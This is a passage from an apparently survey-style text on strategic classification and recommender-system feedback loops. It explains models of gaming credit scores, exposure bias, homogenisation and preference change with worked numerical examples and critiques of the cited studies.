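The example assumes that a higher score never makes anyone a better borrower. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes causal features, which can change a person's true label, from proxy features, which can't. Opening more credit cards may raise someone's credit score without making them more creditworthy, while studying harder to get into a school may make someone a better student.

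If raising a score did make people better borrowers, a threshold of 0.5 would lead people who started between 0.3 and 0.5 to become qualified, and the lender would be right to accept them. At 0.7, these people would not try, because the threshold would be out of reach. The lender would make no errors in either case, so measuring only accuracy would not reveal that 70 per cent of the population would end up qualified at 0.5 but only 50 per cent at 0.7.

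The lender can't tell from the scores which kind of change has taken place, because both produce a cluster at the threshold. It has to wait to see whether the people in that cluster repay their loans. A firm that wants to encourage improvement also has to know which features affect the outcome, and it can't learn that from a correlation in old data, as the example of the unread books shows. According to *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) examined how a rule can lead people to invest effort well, and a 2020 paper by Miller and others connected learning to the causal mechanisms behind the features.

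### Applicants who are too rational

The standard model assumes that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that these assumptions are a poor basis for predicting behaviour or choosing a rule.

It implies an empty gap in the data just below the threshold. If the lender uses a threshold of 0.7, a fifth of the population should score exactly 0.7, and nobody should score between 0.5 and 0.7. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required 620 for their best rates, but the distribution of scores was smooth there. They acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, since lenders also used other information and different cutoffs.

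The distribution of scores on New York's high-school exams showed sharp jumps at the pass marks. Teachers were adjusting scores during grading, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Teachers and pupils both knew the cutoffs, but teachers could set marks precisely, while pupils had much less control over their exact marks.

The stable points can also disappear if some people don't respond to the threshold. When everyone responds perfectly to a threshold of 0.65, the gap below it is empty, so the lender sees no benefit in a lower threshold. If a tenth of applicants never change their scores, some qualified people remain in the gap, and the lender can accept them by lowering the threshold to 0.5. That attracts unqualified applicants again, and retraining gradually raises the threshold to about 0.595 before dropping it back to 0.5. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved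 that, when the chance of being qualified rises steadily with the score, adding any share of people who never change their scores removes every stable threshold. A threshold of 0.7 would still be optimal for the lender, with an error of 0.02, but retraining would move the lender away from it.

The third criticism concerns the optimal rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues considered all populations in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and a lower threshold never turns an accepted person into a rejected one. Under mild conditions, the standard model gives the highest optimal threshold of these populations, and so the highest social burden. In the example, it isn't worthwhile for any unqualified person to reach a score above 0.7, so a higher threshold could only exclude qualified people. If some people respond less than perfectly, a lower threshold may be enough.

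As an alternative, the paper proposes noisy response, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose half the applicants believe the threshold is 0.1 lower than it is, and half believe it is 0.1 higher. Those who aim too low gain nothing, because they stop short of the real threshold. Those who aim too high are accepted if they move, but fewer of them find the move worthwhile. Any threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 is then optimal, with an error of 0.05. A lender that used 0.7 because it is optimal under the standard model would have an error of 0.15 and impose a higher burden.

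Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that noise with a smooth distribution restores locally stable points, where no small change to the rule would look better on current data. They also showed that a firm can estimate how people will respond by studying individuals' costs and mistakes, without deploying any rule. But the firm would depend on those estimates, and people's mistakes may change as they learn more about the rule.

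Keeping the rule secret can make such mistakes more harmful. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies firms that hide their rule but assume people respond as if they knew it. Suppose the lender secretly uses 0.7 and applicants all believe the threshold is 0.69. Those who started between 0.49 and 0.69 move to 0.69, and those between 0.69 and 0.7 stay put. The lender rejects all of them, including qualified applicants who make up a fifth of the population, so a misunderstanding of 0.01 raises the error from 0 to 0.2. If applicants believed the threshold was 0.71, the error would be only 0.01.

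Podimata's survey finds growing interest in people who know only part of the decision rule, but no standard model of what they know. Most of the literature still assumes that everyone can change their features in response to the rule and that the firm knows how hard those changes are for them.

### Who leads and who follows

The Stackelberg model also assumes that applicants react before the firm changes its rule again. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts. If the firm updates much faster than applicants do, it is always responding to their current behaviour, which makes the applicants the leaders.

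Both sides can benefit if the lender refits quickly and applicants as a group leave their scores alone. The lender would settle on a threshold of 0.5, accept exactly the people it accepts at 0.7, and make no errors, and no applicant would spend money or effort on raising a score. Raising scores would do little for the group because the lender would soon adjust. But an applicant with a score of 0.45 would still gain by raising it alone, so the result depends on applicants learning how the rule responds to them as a group.

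Zrnic and colleagues found that in standard learning settings, both the firm and the applicants can prefer this reversed order, in which the applicants lead. They also showed that the firm, by choosing how often it updates its model, can make the process converge to the equilibrium with either side leading. A firm that retrains more often may therefore give up its position as leader without intending to.

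### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) worked with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya to test a rule designed to anticipate gaming. Their app imitated digital lenders, which calculate credit scores from how people use their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people if their phone use resembled that of a particular group, such as high earners. Using a phone like a high earner for a week doesn't raise a person's income, so any change people made in response to the payments was gaming.

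In some weeks the researchers gave participants no reason to change their behaviour and recorded how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen action, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. The researchers used the responses to estimate what each behaviour costs to manipulate. In their model, changing a behaviour by d units costs ½·k·d², so someone who earns b per unit changes it by b/k.

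The estimates in the online appendix of August 2026 put k at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.480 for calls made, in US cents per squared action. A payment of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts or two extra calls a week. In the 2020 analysis, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

The researchers then compared two scoring rules. The ordinary rule was fitted to normal behaviour using LASSO, a regression method that keeps only the most useful features. To identify high earners, it added 0.625 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule also accounted for the predicted gaming. It reduced the weight on texts to 0.107 cents, but reduced the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents.

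Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the formula and could try out different behaviours on a calculator. Averaged over three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity), the typical prediction error was:

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

When people could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 13 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's. In a 2025 revision, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosure worsens the ordinary rule's performance by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 points) and the robust rule's by 9.3 per cent (standard error 4.2). In this experiment, using the robust rule therefore removed more than half of the loss in performance from disclosure. This weakens the argument companies often make for secrecy, that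 people would game a public rule.

The experiment is better evidence for the robust rule than for the model of perfectly rational people behind it. Participants who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts on average. Both changes were in the rewarded direction, but their standard errors were 9 and 15, so neither is clearly different from zero. Participants who didn't see the formula tended to move in the wrong direction, again with large standard errors. The comparisons between rules when the formula was shown rest on only 252 participant-weeks for the ordinary rule and 216 for the robust one. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income to begin with, so the income rule had little accuracy to lose.

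The usual alternative to anticipating gaming is to retrain after it happens. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, one of which was highly predictive but easy to manipulate. They chose the example to show how badly ordinary methods can fail. The first rule had a squared error of 0.27 on normal behaviour and 3,961 once people responded to it. Retraining on only the latest data alternated between rules that put high and low weight on the easily manipulated behaviour. Retraining on all past data reduced the error to 4.4 after three rounds and 2.1 after a hundred, while the robust rule, which anticipates gaming, reached 1.9 immediately. When the researchers gave the robust method manipulation costs that were double the true ones and ignored links between behaviours, its error was 10.8. That was higher than the error after a few rounds of retraining on all past data,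 but far lower than the first rule's error once people responded.

Few lenders could run months of experiments to measure these costs, so the 2026 appendix tests estimates from hypothetical survey questions. The survey's estimate of the cost of manipulating the number of texts sent was about 100 times too high. Even so, the researchers' model of behaviour predicted that, when the formula was public, a rule based on the survey estimates would achieve about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement over LASSO in predicting income. It predicted no improvement over LASSO for intelligence. The survey-based rules still need to be tested on people who would gain from gaming them.

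## How a recommender and its users feed back into each other

A recommender system chooses which of a platform's videos, songs or products each user sees. It estimates the user's tastes from past behaviour, ranks the items and shows the top few. It then logs what the user does with them and retrains on the enlarged log, so its next estimate depends partly on what it chose to show.

Many systems estimate a user's taste for an item by giving each a list of numbers, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, if the entries stand for comedy and horror, a user with (0.8, 0.1) and a film with (0.9, 0.3) get a score of 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Real systems learn the entries from the log, and the entries rarely have such clear meanings. An older method, matrix factorization, fits them directly to the table of who consumed what. The standard design now computes them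 with two neural networks, one for users and one for items, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026).

### States, updates and outputs

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe the loop with what they call a formal interaction model. The recommender, each user and each creator have an internal state x, an update rule f and an output rule g:

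xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)
yₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Here u is the input, y is the output, and w stands for chance and outside influences. A user's state might be their tastes, and a creator's state might be a decision about what to make. The recommender outputs recommendations, which are inputs for users and creators, and their clicks and uploads are inputs for the recommender. A model counts as a formal interaction model only if the recommendations change the internal states of the people involved.

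A distribution map, by contrast, describes the whole population's data and doesn't track individuals. If a thousand sports fans switch to news and a thousand news readers switch to sports, the distribution of tastes stays the same. A model of individuals records those changes, but whoever builds it has to specify how each person reacts.

In the paper's introductory example, a platform picks the quality q of the next video for a single user. The user's attention span x halves each round and grows with the quality of the video:

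x′ = 0.5x + q

Watch time is q·x, the quality of the videos times the user's attention. If quality stays at q, attention settles at 2q, so better videos increase watch time both directly and by building up attention.

Adding a cost of quality, which Dean and colleagues don't include, shows what a platform can lose by ignoring its influence on attention. Suppose a video of quality q costs q³, in the same units as watch time, so that with attention x the payoff is qx − q³. A platform that treats attention as fixed raises quality until the next small increase would cost as much as it adds in watch time, which is when 3q² = x. Since attention settles at 2q, it ends up at q = 2/3, with a long-run payoff of 16/27. A platform that accounts for its effect on attention maximises 2q² − q³, so it chooses q = 4/3 and gets 32/27, twice as much.

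The lower quality corresponds to a performatively stable model, and the higher quality to a performatively optimal one. If the platform starts at 4/3 and optimises again each time attention settles, it cuts quality to 0.94, then 0.79, 0.73 and 0.70, approaching 2/3.

Dean and colleagues see four uses for such models. Researchers can specify users' reactions in a simulator, monitor how strong the reactions are on a real platform, anticipate the effects of a change, and control those effects through the algorithm or public policy. In the literature on recommenders, they found much work on anticipating and controlling effects but little on specifying and monitoring reactions. This gap is serious because the best decision can depend heavily on the strength of the reaction. If the user in the example kept 90 per cent of their attention each round instead of half, the best quality would be 20/3,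 five times as high.

### When only the data change

Recommendations can also distort the data even when users' tastes stay fixed. Dean and colleagues exclude this case from their definition because nothing inside the user changes, but the recommender still learns from data it helped produce.

Suppose film A appeals to 50 of every 100 users and film B to 60. Everyone looks at the first position on the page, but only 40 per cent look at the second. If the platform starts with A first, it records 50 clicks for A and 24 for B per 100 users. A recommender that ranks by clicks then keeps A first, and more data collected under this ranking only strengthens the apparent evidence for A. If the platform had started with B first, B would have had 60 clicks and A 20. Both rankings are stable, although the second produces 80 clicks and the first only 74.

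Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this kind of loop in communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived each round, and every user consumed one item they had not consumed before. On average, users knew 98 per cent of an item's value to them, so recommendations influenced them mainly through an item's position in the ranking. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as valuable.

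The researchers compared recommenders based on popularity, item content, matrix factorization and social connections with a random one and an ideal one that knew every item's true value to each user. They either trained each system once, after 50 rounds, or retrained it every round after the first ten. The simulations ran for 100 rounds under both schedules, although the paper also mentions 1,000. The results are averages over ten simulated communities.

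To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one most similar to them according to the recommender. They then divided the number of items both users had consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed. If each user had consumed ten items and five of those were the same, the pair would score 5/15, or one third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should find some of the same items, so the researchers compared each pair's score with its score under ideal recommendations.

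When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they were retrained repeatedly, the overlap rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one and kept growing, but the value users received did not increase to match. Users who lost the most value tended to have the most excess overlap with their partners. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes the recommender represents poorly may lose more value.

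Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, repeated the simulation with 400 trials per recommender and got qualitatively similar results. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, then changed one line of code out of hundreds, to pair users by their true tastes instead of the recommender's estimates of those tastes. With this change, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than ideal recommendations did, which reversed the original conclusion for both.

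The original pairing probably exaggerates the effect, because it matches users the recommender considers similar, and the recommender tends to show such users the same items. But Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and every recommender except the random one still produced more overlap than the ideal one. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence of users becoming more alike across the whole population than of users becoming more like their closest neighbours.

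Users can also become more alike without narrowing their individual ranges. Winecoff and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation by Aridor and others in which recommendations kept individual users from narrowing their range but made users more similar to one another.

### Popular items become more popular

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from about a million film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users picked films from their recommendations, and the researchers added these choices to the data and retrained the recommender. Under all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue.

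Women had supplied only a quarter of the original ratings. Their recorded tastes shifted more than men's did, and towards the original average of all users, which men dominated. Mansoury and colleagues note that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The simulation probably overstates the speed of the effect, because its users never found a film on their own, so all the new data came from recommendations.

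In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years in which a recommender was retrained every month, using the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. For each choice, a user picked from a list of 20 recommendations with probability η and otherwise chose independently. The simulations covered eight algorithms and five values of η from 0 to 1.

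They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if people consume all items equally often and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all consumption. With the Amazon data, moving from no reliance on recommendations to complete reliance raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 under SpectralCF, the algorithm with the largest increase. The average overlap between users' purchases more than doubled under three of the eight algorithms. With the Last.fm data, overlap rose by at most 15 per cent and concentration changed little. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) likewise found that most algorithms concentrated purchases on fewer items, but only some made users more alike.

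Barlacchi and colleagues also measured how evenly each person spread their consumption over the items they had tried. This individual diversity fell during each simulation, which the researchers attribute to the feedback loop. At the end of the two years, it was generally higher when people relied more on recommendations, most clearly on Last.fm.

The recommender can't be the only cause, because the decline appears at every value of η, apparently including zero, when nobody follows recommendations. In the model, past choices would shape later ones even without a recommender, because 40 per cent of the items that users consider when choosing for themselves are the ones they have consumed most, and another 40 per cent are the most popular overall.

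### Correcting for exposure

A platform can explore by sometimes showing items that its current estimates don't favour. In the two-film example, it could swap the films' positions on a random tenth of visits. Film A would get 50 clicks per 100 visits in first place and 20 in second, which would show that the second position gets 40 per cent as much attention as the first. Film B would get more clicks than film A in each position, so the platform would learn to rank B first.

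Swapping gives some users a worse ranking. If B is already first, each 100 swapped visits produce 74 clicks instead of 80, so swapping on a tenth of visits loses 0.6 clicks per 100 visits overall. The loss can be much larger in a big catalogue, where a randomly chosen item is unlikely to interest the person who sees it.

The platform can correct the log by weighting by the probability of exposure, which means dividing each item's clicks by the probability that a user saw it. B's 24 clicks per 100 visits in second place become 24/0.4 = 60, its true appeal. But the division also magnifies chance variation. The platform needs nearly five times as many visits to estimate B's appeal as precisely as it could with B in first place. If users saw B only 1 per cent of the time, it would need about 250 times as many. Weighting cannot estimate the appeal of an item that nobody saw, because that item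 has no clicks.

In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users less alike while increasing the value they received. They left a full study for later work.

If the platform doesn't know how likely each user was to be shown each item, it can try to use causal adjustment to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of taste. Users who were shown a horror film probably already liked horror more than others did, since the recommender chose them for that reason. A researcher can compare users with similar histories who received different recommendations, or use an accidental change in what people saw. The platform then doesn't have to make deliberately worse recommendations, but the researcher must assume that the groups don't differ in some unrecorded way that affects their choices. And if the recommender always shows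 the same items to people with the same history, there are no such differences to compare, as with the lender whose predictions depended only on debt.

Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms at least record which recommender was running when they log users' behaviour. The same bias affects tests of new recommenders, because testing on one recommender's log favours similar recommenders. Users had more chances to click on the items that those recommenders would choose. The MovieLens data, which researchers often use to compare algorithms, come from a site that makes recommendations itself.

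Correcting the estimates doesn't necessarily spread attention more evenly. Once the platform moves B to first place, clicks become more concentrated, splitting 60 to 20 instead of 50 to 24. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that amplifying popularity can be beneficial if it brings a good item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it.

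### Controlling exposure over time

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that even perfect predictions can leave attention badly distributed, because a small difference in score can become a large difference in visibility. They treat ranking as a control problem, in which the recommender, like a thermostat, measures the current state, compares it with a target and adjusts its output.

In one of their examples, three creators serve two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. Each user sees one item, and its value to them depends on their group:

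| User group | Size | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Showing everyone their favourite creator produces a total value of 189. But Creator 2 then gets only 10 of the 210 views, about 5 per cent, and creators with less than 10 per cent of the views tend to leave. Once Creator 2 has gone, the value for each user in the small group drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

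If the platform guaranteed every creator 15 per cent of views, each would almost certainly stay. But the total value would fall from 189 to about 150, largely because people would be forced to see Creator 3's work, which hardly anyone wants. De Pasquale and colleagues also consider guaranteeing each creator views in proportion to how much users value their work. This can keep Creator 2 while giving Creator 3 almost no views, for a total value of about 178.

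The survey emphasises how much the small group gains in the long run. But the total would be 182 if the platform let Creator 2 leave, so the large groups lose more than the small group gains when the platform keeps this creator at 15 per cent of views. Whether the platform should keep the creator depends on how much weight the small group should get, or on benefits that the example leaves out. For instance, De Pasquale and colleagues mention that an unpopular creator may be the only source of some viewpoint.

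A platform doesn't have to meet an exposure target in every ranking. With proportional control, it adds a bonus to the scores of any group of items that has fallen behind schedule:

adjusted score = predicted value + γ × shortfall

The gain γ determines how strongly the system reacts to a shortfall, and the bonus is zero for groups that are on or ahead of schedule. Suppose a group of items should get 700 views in a week, or 100 a day. If it has only 240 after three days, the shortfall is 60. With γ = 0.001, each of its items gets a bonus of 0.06, enough for an item with a score of 0.50 to overtake one with 0.55. The platform can catch up when interested users are online, such as when sports fans visit at the weekend, so it loses less value than if it met the target in every ranking.

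De Pasquale and colleagues explain that this simple rule is equivalent to online gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, applied to maximising value subject to the exposure targets. The rule is fast enough for live rankings. But it takes the predicted values as given, so any errors that past exposure put into them carry over into its rankings. Someone also has to choose the targets, and choosing them well requires knowing how exposure affects whether creators and users stay. De Pasquale and colleagues chose the 10 per cent threshold in the three-creator example for illustration, and a platform would have to measure its own threshold.

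## Recommenders that change what users like

In most of those simulations, recommendations changed what people saw and what the platform recorded, but not what people liked. If tastes change too, as attention did in the video example, correcting the log for exposure isn't enough, because the platform is changing the tastes it is trying to measure. In some models of this effect, people come to like whatever they see more of, while in others they get tired of it.

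### Interest that feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In their simplest model, each showing changes it to

μ′ = (1 + k)μ + b.

Interest does not change at the balance point, μ = −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, repeated showings bring interest to this point from any starting level. If k is positive, they drive interest away from it, and the distance grows by a factor of 1 + k each time. For example, with k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, the balance point is 1. A user who starts at 1.2 moves to 1.22, 1.24 and 1.27, and reaches 24 after 50 showings, while a user who starts at 0.8 reaches −22.

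Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. Their general result allows for random changes in interest. Apart from a technical continuity condition, it requires only a threshold above which showing the item always has some chance of raising interest and below which it always has some chance of lowering it. Interest is then certain to pass any limit eventually, although it may come back.

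This "weak" degeneracy can be harmless in practice. Suppose interest moves one point per showing and, whenever it isn't at zero, moves back towards zero nine times out of ten. The condition holds, but interest would take more than a billion billion showings, on average, to get 20 points from zero. Strong degeneracy, the paper's term for interest going to an extreme and staying there, also requires that the steps be limited in size and that interest far from the threshold move further away by at least a fixed amount per showing, on average.

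The paper's simulation had one user and 100 items, five of which the recommender showed at each step. The probability that the user clicked on an item rose with their interest in it, μ, from 50 per cent at μ = 0 to 73 per cent at μ = 1. A click changed that interest by δ, and ignoring the item changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ, between −0.01 and 0.01. If δ is 0.01, a user with an interest of 1 gains 0.0046 per showing on average and a user with an interest of −1 loses as much, so showing the same item can strengthen either a liking or a dislike.

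Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Interests changed fastest under one that always chose the items with the highest δ, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five. They changed more slowly under two standard bandit algorithms, which had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random recommendations. Except under random recommendations, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. More accurate predictions therefore sped up the change. But adding a little noise to the perfect predictions sped it up even more, because the recommender then found items that reinforced interest more strongly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

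In this simulation, about half the items have a negative δ. Clicking on one of them makes the user like it less, so interest in it tends to return to zero. The paper's statement that every interest goes to an extreme therefore can't be right for these items.

A user's interest in an item can't drift without limit if the platform shows the item only a limited number of times. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend random exploration and a catalogue that keeps growing. In their simulation, adding new items fast enough stopped the drift under random recommendations and both bandit algorithms, but not under the two recommenders with perfect information. The remedy also depends on what counts as an item. In the model, an item can be a whole category, such as football, and adding new football videos doesn't limit how often the platform shows football.

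### Moving towards what one likes and away from the rest

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let a user's reaction depend on how well the item fits. The user's taste is a list of numbers p and the item is a list r, as in recommenders that multiply such lists to predict a score. Both have length 1, so only their directions matter, and the score ⟨p, r⟩ is the cosine of the angle between them. After the user sees the item, the taste becomes

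p + η⟨p, r⟩r, rescaled to length 1,

where η measures how impressionable the user is. A positive score moves the taste towards the item and a negative score moves it away. This pattern is called biased assimilation, and earlier researchers used the same rule to study political opinions.

If η is 0.5 and the platform keeps showing the item r = (1, 0) to a user with p = (0.71, 0.71), the user starts 45° from the item. The score is 0.71, so the rule adds 0.35 to the first entry. The result, (1.06, 0.71), is 34° from the item. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η, here 1.5. (The paper states a slower rate, but its proof gives this one.) A user who starts at 135° moves away from the item in steps of the same size.

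| Times shown | Angle, first user | Score | Angle, second user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 0.71 | 135° | −0.71 |
| 1 | 34° | 0.83 | 146° | −0.83 |
| 2 | 24° | 0.91 | 156° | −0.91 |
| 3 | 17° | 0.96 | 163° | −0.96 |

In the long run, users who start less than 90° from the item come to match it perfectly, those who start more than 90° away come to oppose it completely, and those at exactly 90° don't move.

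Users like these are easy to please. An item 80° away from the user scores 0.17 at first, but more than 0.99 after ten showings. For the user who starts at 45°, the total shortfall from a perfect score over all future showings is about 0.62, which is less than the shortfall from showing an item to which the user is indifferent once. If the platform doesn't know which side of 90° a user is on, it can show one of two roughly opposite items for a while and switch to the other if the user reacts negatively.

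When everyone sees the same content, this rule splits a population into two opposite camps, even if the content is random. Personalised recommendations don't have to cause this split, because each user's taste moves towards the item recommended to that user. But if a thousand people with slightly different tastes all have the same nearest item, they end up with identical tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse".

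They then ask how a platform could leave a user's taste as it is. It could show a mixture of items whose pulls cancel out. Suppose the platform has one item 30° to the left of the user's taste and another 30° to the right, and shows each half the time. If the user also becomes less impressionable over time, the taste settles at its original direction. Otherwise it keeps wobbling around that direction. Always showing the nearest item works only if that item matches the taste perfectly, because the taste moves to the item.

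The same method fails when the items are 60° to either side of the user's taste. The first showing tilts the taste slightly towards one item, so the user likes that item more and the other less. The taste tends to end up about 90° from where it started, with the user liking one item and disliking the other. A platform therefore needs enough items close to a user's taste to keep it in place. It also has to find out what that taste is, and every item it shows to do so changes the taste a little.

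Even where the mixture works, the user scores both 30° items at only 0.87 every time, whereas repeating just one of them would raise its score almost to 1. A platform that earns more from higher scores would therefore do better by changing the user's taste.

### Boredom and recovery

Somebody who hears a song ten times in a row may like it less each time. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level s, which starts at zero. Leaving out random noise, it changes each round to

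s′ = γ(s + 1) if the platform shows the item, and
s′ = γs if it doesn't.

The user's enjoyment of an item is b − λs, where b is the enjoyment when the item is fresh, s is the user's current satiation with it, and λ is how much each unit of satiation reduces enjoyment. A share γ of the satiation, between 0 and 1, remains after each round. If b = 10, λ = 4 and γ = 0.5, repeated plays of a song are worth 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, falling towards 6. Skipping the song for one round raises its value from 6 to 8, and skipping it for two raises it to 9.

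Alternating two such songs gives a long-run average of 8.7 per round, and rotating three gives 9.4. Leqi and colleagues proved that when all items have the same parameters, the best plan is to cycle through them. A greedy recommender, which always picks whatever the user would enjoy most right now, cycles through them in this way.

If items differ, a greedy recommender can miss the best total. Suppose there are three rounds and two songs, worth 5.75 and 5 when fresh, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The greedy recommender plays the better song twice, after which both songs are worth 5, and gets a total of 16. Playing the weaker song in the second round lets the user's enjoyment of the better one recover, which raises the total to 16.25. Leqi and colleagues therefore propose first estimating how quickly the user tires of each item and recovers, then planning several rounds ahead.

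In *Recharging Bandits*, Immorlica presents a related model, developed with Kleinberg, in which enjoyment of an item depends only on the time since it last appeared. Enjoyment rises with the wait, but each extra round of waiting adds less. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) credits Kleinberg and Immorlica with showing that greedy choice earns at least half the best possible total in this setting. The 2021 paper also shows that greedy choice can do arbitrarily badly under more general patterns of boredom and recovery. According to *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023), Immorlica and Kleinberg also found a more elaborate method that gets as close to the best total as the planner likes.

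A platform that maximises enjoyment will vary its recommendations if users get bored, and narrow them if users come to like what they see. Both effects can occur in the same person: a listener may tire of a song within days, but prefer its genre to all others after a year of hearing similar songs.

### Tastes that depend on past choices

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) covers a wider range of reactions. The platform shows a menu, and the user picks one item from it. A memory vector v records the share of the user's past choices that went to each item, and the user picks item i with probability proportional to f_i(v). The platform doesn't know the functions f_i in advance.

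Suppose the menu always offers one comedy and one horror film, and the weight of each genre is 0.1 + 0.9 × (its share of past choices)². A user whose past choices are 60 per cent comedy picks comedy 63 per cent of the time, so the share of comedy tends to grow until it levels off at about 87 per cent. If horror had the same early lead, the user would tend towards 87 per cent horror instead. But if the formula used the share instead of its square, the user would pick comedy only 58 per cent of the time, and the two genres would drift back to an even split. Small differences in how habits form can therefore decide whether a user ends up watching mostly one genre (a "rabbit hole").

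Each choice also brings the platform a reward, such as advertising revenue, which can change unpredictably from round to round. Agarwal and Brown proved that no algorithm can always match the best fixed mix of menus in the long run, even if it knows the functions f_i. Some mixes earn a high reward only if the platform commits to them early, and it can't undo this later.

They therefore set an easier target, the set of consumption patterns that the platform could bring about regardless of the user's past choices. Their algorithm's total shortfall against the best sufficiently varied pattern in this set grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If users always have a reasonable chance of picking any item on the menu, this set includes, at least approximately, all highly varied patterns.

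Agarwal and Brown see this as a reason for platforms to offer variety in their own interest, since variety keeps users away from habits that are hard to reverse. The theorem shows only that a platform that restricts itself to varied consumption can find the most profitable version of it, and a rabbit hole might still be more profitable.

*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) models users whose older choices influence their preferences less than recent ones. If the weight of a choice falls by 1 per cent each round, memory effectively covers the last 100 rounds. When memory is long and a user's liking for an item rises roughly in proportion to its share of that memory, the algorithm can compete with almost any pattern of consumption, including very narrow ones. Such simple habits therefore give the platform a great deal of control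 over what the user ends up choosing. When memory is short and habits are more complicated, the platform may need an impractical number of rounds to reach even an easier target.

### Testing whether tastes stay fixed

The exact rules in these models are assumptions, even where psychological research supports the general idea, as it does for satiation. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest assumption, that tastes don't change. They recommended comics from several categories to crowdworkers, who rated their enjoyment of each comic. Some participants saw the categories in rotation, and others saw a run of comics from one category before the next. The order affected how much people enjoyed a category, which would not have happened if tastes were fixed, so the researchers concluded that the assumption fails.

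Dean and colleagues cite this study when they write that recommenders can shape viewers' preferences. It is good evidence that algorithms should not treat enjoyment as constant, but weaker evidence of lasting changes in taste. Someone who rates the tenth political cartoon in a row lower than the first may only be temporarily tired of them.

### When changing tastes pays

A recommender can change users' tastes without increasing its reward. Whether the reward increases depends on what is rewarded and how far into the future rewards are counted. Suppose a user watches local history, which brings the platform 0.6 units of engagement per visit. Celebrity gossip brings only 0.4 at first, but engagement rises by 0.1 with each visit, up to 0.9, as the user becomes more interested.

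| Visits | Total from history | Total from gossip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

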